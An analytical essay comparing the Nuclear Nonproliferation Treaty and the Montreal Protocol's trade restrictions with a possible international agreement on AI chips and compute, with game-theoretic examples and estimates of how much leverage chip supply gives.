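China announced in August 1991 that it would join the treaty, two months after France had announced the same, and it joined in March 1992. France's decision had left China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that had not committed to joining. China also wanted to repair its foreign relations after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and its growing civilian nuclear industry could benefit from foreign partners.

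Access to reactors was probably not the deciding factor in China's joining the treaty. In the 1980s, while still outside it, China had bought two French power reactors for Daya Bay, near Hong Kong. The suppliers' 1992 rule did not threaten China's access either, because it required full-scope safeguards only in countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status. The United States held back its civil nuclear agreement with China for years, but mainly over China's exports to other countries.

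The treaty also required little of China. China could keep its arsenal and did not have to admit inspectors to all its civilian plants. Its main new duties were not to help other countries build weapons and to require safeguards on its nuclear exports. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 but later sold Pakistan two more reactors, arguing that an agreement made before it joined covered them. Since 2016 it has opposed India's entry to the group because India has not signed the NPT.

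China's accession shows that Beijing can move from denouncing an arms-control regime to defending its rules. But China joined as one of the treaty's five privileged members and never had to accept the inspections that a country such as Japan accepts.

### Did the treaty prevent anyone from building a bomb?

More than 30 countries have explored nuclear weapons, and nine now have them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But that record would look much the same if only countries that did not want nuclear weapons had joined.

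In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared countries' behaviour statistically and tried to correct for this selection problem by accounting for how willing each government was to commit in the first place. Countries that had ratified the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS cites two reasons from their work why the treaty might have this effect. Inspections reduce uncertainty about what other countries are doing, which makes cheating riskier, and the treaty also affects politics inside member countries.

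Other studies have reached different conclusions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found 13 studies that had tested for a link between the treaty and proliferation, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes the results as varied. It also raises the possibility that statistics cannot settle the question. Nearly every country has joined, so there are few non-members for comparison, and those that stayed out were unusual. India, Pakistan and Israel each faced an enemy they had recently fought. A higher rate of weapons programmes among non-members may therefore reflect these conflicts rather than the effect of the treaty.

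Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is the best reason to think the treaty had some effect. It does not separate the effect of promised access from the effects of inspection or the assurance that neighbours would also forgo nuclear weapons.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

A treaty that rewards restraint with nuclear technology might help spread nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He concluded that no form of assistance was "proliferation-proof", since even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, raised the risk.

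Some of the apparent effect of assistance may come from dangers the recipients already faced, because suppliers did not choose their customers at random. In a companion study of the same agreements, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries supplied nuclear technology to strengthen allies, to support the enemies of their enemies, and to build ties between democracies. He found very little support for the idea that concern about nonproliferation guided them. Allies and enemies of enemies are often in dangerous places, which is itself a reason to want a bomb.

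His two case studies, India and Pakistan, give another reason to doubt that the finding applies to the treaty. Neither country ever joined, so the cases show what can happen when a country gets access without accepting inspection of all its nuclear facilities, an arrangement the suppliers tried to end in 1992.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the bargain more directly by studying the technical help that the IAEA gives member states. Using records of projects since 1972, they found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were significantly more likely to seek weapons. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, and includes the processes needed to make a bomb. Countries already planning a weapon might have asked for this help for that reason, so the help may not have caused their weapons programmes. The finding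 is still consistent with the physical difference between a reactor and the plants that make and reprocess its fuel.

Others have argued that civilian nuclear programmes can make it harder for a country to build weapons. Hymans (2011) studied Yugoslavia and concluded that international cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build them. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller accepted that an energy programme gives a country useful skills but argued that it also creates political obstacles to a bomb. Outsiders are more likely to notice a secret weapons effort beside a civilian programme, and a country with reactors to fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Miller attributes these obstacles largely to governments that feared civilian programmes would spread weapons and acted to prevent it.

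These findings conflict less than they appear to. Nuclear assistance made a bomb easier to build, but inspections and dependence on suppliers made trying to build one riskier. Which effect was stronger depended on what the suppliers had sold and how far they could monitor and threaten the buyer's use of it.

### Threats and the two superpowers

Miller had earlier examined the threat of sanctions in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He argued that sanctions deterred countries from starting weapons programmes, but that this success was hidden because sanctions seldom stopped programmes already under way. After Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made American sanctions credible, countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection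 became less likely to start a programme. The countries that still started one were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions failed against them. Miller's later paper implies that civilian nuclear supply adds to the deterrent, since it gives Washington one more thing to cut off.

Research on particular countries also attributes much of the restraint to American pressure. Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up weapons programmes. Several of them stood to lose American protection as well as nuclear fuel.

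Washington could not have done this everywhere alone. Coe and Vaynman (2015) built a game-theoretic model of the treaty's origins that combines two familiar views of the NPT, as a grand bargain that most countries accept willingly and as a cartel that the nuclear powers use to keep others out. In their model, the superpowers must collude to coerce the countries that would otherwise refuse, because if only one superpower stops its allies from arming, its rival gains. The superpowers can manage this coercion only if most other countries comply voluntarily.

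They supported the model with a history of how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and with data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply. The historian Hal Brands, in a review in Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, noted that the model implies a country will forgo nuclear weapons more readily if it expects the great powers to stop its rivals too, because abstaining will not leave it at a disadvantage.

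Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in the forum, thought the model gave too little weight to the wider Cold War. Moscow worried above all about West German nuclear weapons, and the approach of strategic parity pushed both superpowers to stabilise Europe. He also stressed that other strategic interests came first when they clashed with nonproliferation. Brands quoted Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, who said that Washington would "set that aside for the time being" when it wanted Pakistan's help. Nuti's account and the model give different reasons for the superpowers' cooperation, but in both the treaty depends on an understanding between rivals. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that growing great-power competition is now eroding that cooperation.

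### How much can access explain?

Access to civilian nuclear technology was probably a minor part of countries' decisions to go without the bomb. Only about thirty countries operate nuclear power plants, while 186 have joined the treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Many members get help from the IAEA in medicine, farming or training, but this probably did not outweigh a serious wish for nuclear weapons. For countries that did consider building them, the behaviour of their rivals and the protection or pressure of a superpower mattered far more than reactor sales.

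Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* models the superpowers as choosing the best mix of threats and bribes. Countries that give up little through restraint join on the treaty's ordinary terms, those that give up more need a separate deal, and the superpowers exclude and punish those that would demand too much. Article IV's general promise of access would then matter mostly to countries that were already inclined to comply.

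Suppliers could win substantial concessions from such countries in return for access. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up the right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which the treaty would have let it keep, in return for American nuclear cooperation. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) discusses such agreements, which American officials came to call the "Gold Standard". India likewise admitted inspectors to more of its civilian plants in return for nuclear supply, though it would not have given up its weapons in the same exchange.

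Access also gave suppliers some of their leverage. The United States could pressure a country by threatening to cut off its reactor fuel only if the country relied on that fuel. India and Pakistan had less to lose from a cutoff, and decades of denying them access did not bring either into the treaty.

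## Does the nuclear bargain fit AI computing power?

AI chips resemble nuclear material in ways that would help suppliers offer access in exchange for restraint. The comparison is weakest for China, which already has the technology that such a bargain would ask it to forgo. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argued that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

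### Is a chip more like uranium or a centrifuge?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, tracking them and keeping them away from "rogue actors". Belfield instead compares training an AI model to enriching uranium. In this comparison, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches the uranium.

A bargain based on access depends on whether chips are more like reactor fuel or centrifuges. A reactor uses up its fuel, so the buyer has to come back for more and the supplier can refuse. A centrifuge keeps working for years, and so does a chip. Nuclear suppliers readily sold fuel to countries under inspection but held back enrichment plants. If chips are more like centrifuges, the nuclear precedent favours withholding them even from a buyer that accepts inspectors.

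Chip buyers also return to their suppliers, but they do so because their chips become outdated. Belfield argues that the best chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them within years or even months. A company that cannot buy the new ones soon becomes uncompetitive. Suppliers therefore have leverage only while chips keep improving quickly.

### Suppliers and sites

Fewer companies can make advanced chips than nuclear equipment, which Baker also counts as a major difference between the two cases. Chip controls could also be narrow. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are state-of-the-art AI chips, so a regime could exempt phones, cars and ordinary computers.

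Critics doubt that suppliers can keep control. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. It cites large-scale chip smuggling and predicts that Chinese companies will learn to make what they cannot buy. The smuggling is well documented, but the prediction is less certain. Chris McGuire said in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as good as Huawei's. He said the gap would grow to seventeen times within two years, based on Huawei's own plans. McGuire worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House and favours keeping them.

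Large data centres are at least as conspicuous as nuclear plants. Belfield estimates that one built for the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. But Baker notes that enrichment scatters distinctive uranium particles that inspectors can detect in samples, and that AI leaves no obvious equivalent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that chips may also sit among ordinary computers or inside military sites.

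The nuclear record suggests small hidden sites would be the bigger problem. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under the treaty's standard safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the standard safeguards missed them. A 5-gigawatt data centre would be very hard to hide, but a few thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse might not be.

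### No chip is useful and hard to misuse

Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, in which up to 5 percent of the atoms are of the type that splits easily, while bomb-makers want about 90 percent. A supplier can therefore sell reactor fuel that cannot explode, and the buyer would need an enrichment plant to turn it into a weapon. This gap in enrichment makes it safer to promise a country access to nuclear fuel.

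AI chips have no such gap. The same H200 can help train a model that designs medicines or one that breaks into computer networks, and a single model may do both. Selling slower chips helps only a little, because buyers can connect more of them, as Huawei does. Belfield mentions chips with built-in limits on networking, which would be closer to low-enriched fuel because a buyer could use them for many small jobs but not for one enormous training run. The limits would have to withstand years of tampering by the chips' owner, and the chips could still run a dangerous model that someone else had trained.

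Countries also give up more by limiting AI than by limiting nuclear technology. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. A country that gives up enrichment can buy fuel abroad and lose little, but one that gives up frontier AI might fall behind in many industries at once.

Nuclear weapons and AI also confer power differently. According to AI Frontiers, a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes its position in the world. AI becomes more valuable by degrees. An AI agreement would therefore lack the clear line that the NPT draws at building a bomb. Negotiators would have to choose a limit, such as an amount of training compute, and justify it to every country just below or above it.

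### Software keeps moving the limit

Physics determines how much plutonium a first bomb needs, so inspectors can use the same figure year after year. But the compute needed for a dangerous AI system falls as developers find more efficient methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that governments may have to monitor more and more compute. McGuire described the extreme case, a small model that anyone could download and run on a personal computer to do serious harm. He did not think anyone had a good answer to it.

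A country that is behind can also save effort through distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. Chip controls do not stop this, and McGuire said distillation becomes more useful to Chinese developers as American models improve.

Some critics conclude that governments should aim for delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous ability first appearing and becoming widely available. Governments could use this time to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases. An agreement on chips could usefully lengthen it, but could not keep an ability scarce for half a century, as the NPT has helped to do with nuclear weapons.

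### What a country keeps if it leaves

Suppose a country with no chip industry joins an agreement and receives 100,000 H200s, each about as fast as an H100. After two years it withdraws and sends the inspectors home, and it can no longer buy chips.

China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents were about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which puts the total near 20 million. Assume that the total doubles every year. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would more than double it, though nobody knows how long such growth will last. After *t* years:

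country's share = 100,000 ÷ (20 million × 2ᵗ)

| Years after delivery | World total, in H100-equivalents | Country's share | H100-equivalents needed to keep its original share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 0.5% | 100,000 |
| 1 | 40 million | 0.25% | 200,000 |
| 2 (withdrawal) | 80 million | 0.13% | 400,000 |
| 3 | 160 million | 0.06% | 800,000 |
| 4 | 320 million | 0.03% | 1.6 million |

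The share would have fallen even if the country had stayed but bought no more chips. By leaving, it loses the chance to buy the additional chips in the last column, and the suppliers' leverage depends on how much it wants them. Withdrawal has no immediate effect, which fits McGuire's warning that a cutoff would take a few years to work. The penalty would be weaker if the world total grew more slowly. At 40 percent growth a year, the country would still have about a quarter of its original share after four years, compared with a sixteenth in the table.

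The country can still do a great deal with its old chips. If they run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, a common rough assumption for training, their daily output is:

100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations

Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which these chips could perform in six days. In about a month, they could perform 10²⁶, which he describes as the emerging threshold for closer government scrutiny. But the largest training run he thinks possible by 2030 would require 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which would take them 160 years.

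More efficient software would make the old chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after four years the country could do with 100,000 chips what would have required 1.6 million when they were delivered. Its share of world compute would have fallen to a sixteenth, but it could build a wider range of systems. A cutoff would therefore hurt a country that wanted to compete at the frontier but do little to stop one that wanted a single dangerous system.

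The same shipment would matter much less to China. It would add about 5 percent to the compute China had at the end of 2025, and it would equal roughly six weeks of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Only supplying millions of chips would give the sellers much leverage, and China would keep all of those chips if it left the regime.

### China is already an AI power

Most NPT members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. China cannot make a similar promise about advanced AI, because its companies already build it. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the host, Sebastian Mallaby, said Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. McGuire was less sure of the gap, but said the best open models, which anyone can download and modify, came from China.

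China also knows from experience that a country can get better terms by acquiring a technology before others write the rules. Before negotiations on the NPT began in earnest in 1965, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara forecast that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation* lists China among them. China had the bomb by the time the treaty was written, so the treaty let it keep weapons that the other seven had to forgo. Beijing would probably expect similar recognition in an agreement on AI, which gives it a reason to catch up before negotiations start.

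Recognition would mean that China keeps its AI systems, helps to write the rules and accepts only limits that also apply to the United States. One model is the IAEA, whose board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). China would also want inspectors to visit American data centres. As a partial precedent, Baker describes how nuclear-weapon states volunteered their commercial plants for inspection, which eased other countries' fears that safeguards would disadvantage their industries.

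The Baruch Plan shows the risk of offering a rival less than this. The United States proposed in 1946 that an international organisation control uranium and all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Other historians whom Hatz cites also blame secrecy, domestic politics and the start of the Cold War, so a fairer plan might have failed too. Still, an agreement that froze each country's present share of compute would leave China far behind, and Beijing could raise the same objection.

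### One agreement for two powers and another for everyone else

China's position suggests two linked agreements. The United States and China would first negotiate with each other, as the two nuclear superpowers did over their own weapons. Both would accept the same limits on training, and each would verify the other's compliance. China's main reward would be American restraint. Washington could also offer chips, but the deal would not depend on them.

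The START treaties, which reduced American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons, show how two rivals can run such an agreement. A joint commission of officials from both countries made decisions only by consensus. But neither country could force the other to stay. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

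The second agreement would offer other countries a bargain like the NPT's, giving them chips or AI services in return for restraint and inspection. Mallaby proposed a version in which the United States and China would restrict powerful open models, then help supply AI to countries that accepted the same restriction. He argued that most countries would have to accept because they depend on American technology, and that only China had any hope of building an alternative. The wider bargain therefore needs China's support. If China stayed outside, it could supply the countries that the United States refused, though for now it has few chips to spare.

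Belfield thought it more likely that American allies would form an international AI agency without China. He cited the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and Western fear of Chinese espionage. Under his proposed chip agreement, China could earn access only as an applicant, a status it would have to accept from the countries now denying it chips.

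McGuire rejected the idea of equal standing. He said that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than keeping a large American lead, and he doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith. In his view, Chinese leaders see arms control as a tool Washington used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

His argument is strongest while the United States can expect to stay well ahead, because it would then be giving up an advantage for promises it might not be able to check. The argument is weaker if Chinese models remain only months behind. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. They do not expect a broad AI agreement until the major powers reach a similar understanding.

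Mutual vulnerability might not require equal amounts of compute. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that each power could threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects, which could deter both from seeking complete dominance. No government has shown that the threat would work, and attacks on data centres could start a war.

Rivals can also cooperate on narrow safety problems without settling who is ahead. McGuire recalled that Washington quietly worked with Moscow on devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. He thought China might likewise accept some AI safety measures out of self-interest, without receiving advanced chips in return.

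A first agreement could be modest. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. The earliest US–Soviet treaties relied on satellites and other intelligence. Later ones let inspectors count intermediate-range missiles, and the two sides opened their long-range missile bases only after that. The United States and China could likewise begin with a few of the largest data centres in each country and leave the export controls in place.

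## How did the Montreal Protocol use trade restrictions to bring countries in?

The Montreal Protocol is the treaty that phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Its members promised to stop trading in these chemicals with countries that didn't join. Montreal is a better test than the nuclear treaty of what happens when trade depends on joining, because the nuclear treaty had let outsiders buy reactors under partial safeguards for more than twenty years.

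The Montreal Protocol mainly restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever they come from, so a country could benefit from other countries' cuts without paying to give up CFCs itself. If only some countries cut production, factories could also move to the rest, which economists call leakage.

### What Article 4 restricted

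The treaty's trade rules are in *Article 4*, which its secretariat at the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes in both original and amended forms. The 1987 version gave members a year from the treaty's start to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban their import from non-parties as well. They were to study banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent.

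The original rules on exports were weaker. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Richer members still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption, which the treaty limited. The amended version of UNEP's *Article 4* replaced these rules with a ban on exports to non-parties by every member from January 1993.

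Members also had to discourage exports of technology for making CFCs to non-members, and could not subsidise such exports. Equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for developing alternatives, was exempt, so non-members could still buy what they needed to comply.

A country could also escape the trade bans without joining. Members could trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that the country was fully complying with the treaty's limits and trade rules, and if it had reported its data. According to an official note from the Global Atmosphere Division, non-parties had until 31 March 1993 to declare that they were complying and to supply the data.

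The amended article applied the same pressure to members that refused later, stricter rules. If a member had not accepted the limits on a chemical, the others had to treat it as a non-party for that chemical.

### More time and money for developing countries

Article 5 allowed developing countries to delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. They could increase their use in the meantime, up to that ceiling. For China and India, with roughly 1.1 billion and 850 million people, this would have allowed:

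(1.1 billion + 0.85 billion) × 0.3 kg ≈ 585,000 tonnes a year

The world used about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs in 1986. China and India could therefore have undone much of what the richer members achieved even if they had joined and obeyed the rules, and outside the treaty they would have had no limit on their CFC use.

The ceiling on ozone-depleting chemicals looked unfair to developing countries. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records one such country's complaint that, under the treaty, poorer countries were to keep their use 70 percent below that of rich ones.

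At that meeting, in London in June 1990, members changed the treaty to end their use of CFCs by 2000, instead of halving it as originally planned, with ten more years for developing countries. They also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a different coolant, for example, the Fund can pay for the conversion.

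The Fund's first executive committee had seven members from richer countries and seven from developing ones, so recipients helped decide how to spend the money. In the amended Article 5, the parties also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the promised finance and technology.

### How China and India came to join

In June 1990, the treaty's 60 members accounted for more than 90 percent of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals. But UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, told the London meeting that two of the countries that had not joined held over a third of the world's people. He said that without agreed incentives for such countries "there could be no meaningful Protocol".

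UNEP's *Annex IV* set the Fund's budget at $160 million for three years and allowed up to $80 million more as other countries joined. The annex named no country, but the negotiators had China and India in mind, and the later increases fit this. When China announced in June 1991 that it would join, the members raised the Fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. India joined in June 1992, and by that December the total was $240 million, according to Hansard (1992). Britain had likewise offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

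At the London meeting, India's representative said the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the amended one met many of their concerns. China's representative said that useful progress had been made. Both promised to recommend the amended treaty at home.

An extra $40 million was small for a country of China's size, less than four cents per person over three years. Richer countries' promise to keep paying was worth more. The Multilateral Fund had a budget of $510 million for the next three years, and Barrett counted $2.27 billion in contributions by July 2007.

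Trade probably also mattered to China and India, though it is hard to say how much. Losing foreign customers was a more serious threat than losing foreign supplies of CFCs, because both countries made their own. China's refrigerator output had grown quickly in the 1980s, and the ban on products containing CFCs, due in 1993, would have closed most foreign markets to those refrigerators. Both countries joined before that ban and the full export ban took effect.

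### Barrett's tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions changed the choice facing each government. Imagine ten identical countries deciding whether to give up CFCs. Doing so costs a country 12 units, and each country's cut is worth 3 to every country, including itself. The net cost of joining is therefore:

12 − 3 = 9

If all ten countries joined, each would gain 10 × 3 − 12 = 18. But each country is 9 better off staying out, whatever the others do. Because of this free-rider problem, nobody joins and all ten miss the gain of 18.

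Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that losing trade with one member costs an outsider 2. If *k* other countries have joined:

gain from joining = 2*k* − 9

| Other countries that have joined | Loss from staying out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9 |
| 2 | 4 | −5 |
| 4 | 8 | −1 |
| 5 | 10 | +1 |
| 7 | 14 | +5 |
| 9 | 18 | +9 |

A country does better outside the treaty until five others have joined. From that tipping point on, it does better inside, and each new member strengthens the case for the next. There are two stable outcomes, one in which nobody joins and one in which everybody does.

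Once every country has joined, members don't have to carry out their threat to restrict trade. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) wrote that members never imposed Montreal's trade restrictions because the threat had been enough. That is slightly too strong, since the import ban took effect in January 1990, before China and India joined. But the bans that would have hurt those two countries most had not yet taken effect when they joined.

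Barrett also explains why non-parties could believe the threat of trade restrictions. A country that cuts off trade usually harms itself, and the more severe the punishment, the less others expect it to be carried out. But the restrictions on CFC trade also kept production from moving to non-parties, so members had their own reason to enforce them.

A fuller version of the model counts the trade that a new member loses with countries still outside. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give the payoffs. With the numbers above, a country that joins *k* others loses 2 for each of the 9 − *k* that remain outside:

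gain from joining = 2*k* − 2(9 − *k*) − 9 = 4*k* − 27

A country now benefits from joining only when seven others have joined. The treaty becomes harder to start, because early members give up more trade than they keep.

If a treaty takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it, none of them has to go first. In the simpler example the right number is six, which gives each country five partners. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret this requirement as a way to get the treaty past its tipping point.

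They also tested the idea in a laboratory, where groups voted on whether to make trade depend on contributing to a shared good. In one version, a single vote imposed the link on everyone, while in the other the link took effect only if the number of votes reached the tipping point. Groups tried the link more often in the first version, but they succeeded more often and did better overall in the second. This suggests that a few countries that impose trade restrictions on their own run a greater risk of ending up with less trade and no cooperation.

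The economist William Nordhaus proposed a related design for climate change, a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common carbon tax and charge a tariff on imports from everyone else. He assumed that outsiders would have agreed beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg consider that promise implausible and show that trade restrictions are less likely to solve the free-rider problem when outsiders can retaliate. China's 2025 restrictions on rare-earth magnets suggest that it would retaliate against a chip regime it disliked.

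### Trade, money or cheap substitutes?

By the London meeting, Article 4 had been public for nearly three years, yet relatively few developing countries had joined. GAO's *International Environment* (1997) describes the Multilateral Fund as the response. The trade threat alone had evidently not been enough to bring them in, at least while its most serious parts were years away. In the year after London, 17 more countries joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. By then the money had arrived and the trade deadlines were closer, so the timing fits both the fund and the trade threat as causes.

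Barrett's model can include both trade restrictions and payments. A payment of 4 lowers the net cost of joining from 9 to 5, which reduces the tipping point from five other members to three. Without a trade restriction, the payment would have to exceed 9 before any country joined. The restriction therefore reduced how much the countries financing the treaty had to pay.

Another explanation is that CFCs were easy to give up. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists reasonable substitutes, strong scientific agreement and a danger that people could easily understand, skin cancer. It adds that the benefits were large enough to justify some influential countries acting alone. In the example, a country would act alone, without a payment or a threat, if its cut cost less than the benefit of 3 it gets from its own action.

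Some chemical companies, including large American ones, also had reasons to support the treaty, because they were already patenting the next generation of coolants and saw an advantage in spreading their use worldwide (Rabe, 2026). Barrett accepts that these conditions were unusually favourable, but points out that the treaty itself opened markets for the substitutes as it closed the old markets.

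Cheap substitutes and industry support are a better explanation for why the early members joined than for why later ones did. Delegates in London worried that a few companies would make "exorbitant profits" from the new chemicals. The patents that led American firms to favour the treaty could make it more expensive for India, which is one reason the Indian government cared so much about access to technology.

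The most direct statistical evidence comes from Wagner (2016), *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*. He modelled ratification as a game in which each government decides in each period whether to join, and the benefits of membership grow over time. He used the dates on which countries ratified Montreal to estimate whether one country's joining hurried or delayed others. Barrett and Dannenberg report his finding that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify, because of the trade restriction.

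The tipping model predicts this pattern, whereas free riding alone would produce the opposite. But Wagner had to infer how governments influenced one another from ratification dates. Countries may also ratify close together because they all hear the same alarming news about the ozone layer, or because a new fund has just opened, and a model can only partly separate these causes. His estimate is also an average across countries, so it can't be used to determine whether China would have joined without the Fund.

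*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) offers weaker support. It found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the treaty's amendments, but countries that open their markets may simply be more willing to join treaties in general.

The evidence suggests that the trade restrictions worked on countries that were already close to joining. Substitutes had lowered the cost of joining, and the Multilateral Fund lowered it further for countries that made their own CFCs and had less to fear from a trade ban.

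*Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theoretic analysis of the treaty, argues that the ten-year grace period for developing countries made the treaty less stable, because a country could trade as a member for a decade and then leave when its own cuts came due. An AI agreement that supplied chips first and required restraint later would have the same weakness.

### What changes when the goods are chips

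Article 4's trade restrictions ended for a country once it joined the Protocol or complied with its terms, whereas American chip controls apply to China whatever it does about AI safety. In Barrett's model, this difference removes the tipping point.

Suppose the other nine countries have all joined, and each withholds trade worth 2 from the tenth whether it joins or not. Outside the treaty, the tenth country loses 18. Inside, it still loses 18 and also pays the net cost of 9. Its gain from joining is:

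(−18 − 9) − (−18) = −9

Tighter controls do not make joining more attractive. If the loss from the controls doubled to 36, the country would be poorer, but it would still be 9 worse off joining than staying out. Controls of this kind might slow China down, but they give it no reason to accept limits.

Supporters of denial can reply that China already bears the loss, and the suppliers only need to attach a new condition to it. If the suppliers promised to lift the controls once China complied, the 18 would become a reason to join. A clause like the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that comply would do this. It could also let Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, keep trading. Taiwan is not a UN member and probably could not join a treaty that included China, but it could comply with one.

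Washington would then have to sell China the chips, even though a Chinese promise to develop AI safely would not resolve its worry about China's armed forces. Members of the Montreal Protocol did not fear what another member might do with a shipment of CFCs during the phase-out, beyond the harm to the ozone layer that the treaty already limited. Unless the agreement also dealt with military uses, the chip controls could work like Article 4 only if Washington gave up part of their original purpose.

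Chips have one advantage over CFCs because a few countries control the supply, so which countries join matters more than how many. Suppose one supplier accounts for 12 of the 18 that an outsider can lose. Joining is worthwhile as soon as that supplier is a member, since the outsider would give up only 9 by joining. But if the supplier later sells to outsiders, the other eight countries can threaten a loss of only 6, and the reason to join disappears. A regime built on American chips would therefore depend heavily on American policy staying the same.

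A second supply chain also weakens the threat, because the excluded country loses less by staying out if it can replace part of what members withhold. The table uses the earlier simple example of nine equal partners and a net cost of 9, and assumes that members lift the restriction for anyone who joins.

| Share of the loss that the country can replace | Loss per member | Other members needed before joining pays |
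|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 7 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 8 |
| 50% | 1 | never pays |
| 75% | 0.5 | never pays |

At 50 percent, a country facing nine members would lose 9 whether it joined or stayed out. Above 50 percent, it does better outside even if everyone else has joined.

The halfway mark follows from the numbers in the example and is not a forecast for China. Chinese chipmakers can still replace only a small part of what a full supply of American chips would bring. But the cost of joining matters just as much, and limits on frontier AI could cost China far more than new coolants did. If the net cost were 15 instead of 9, the tipping point would vanish once China could replace a sixth of the loss. At 18 or more, there would be no tipping point even if China made no chips.

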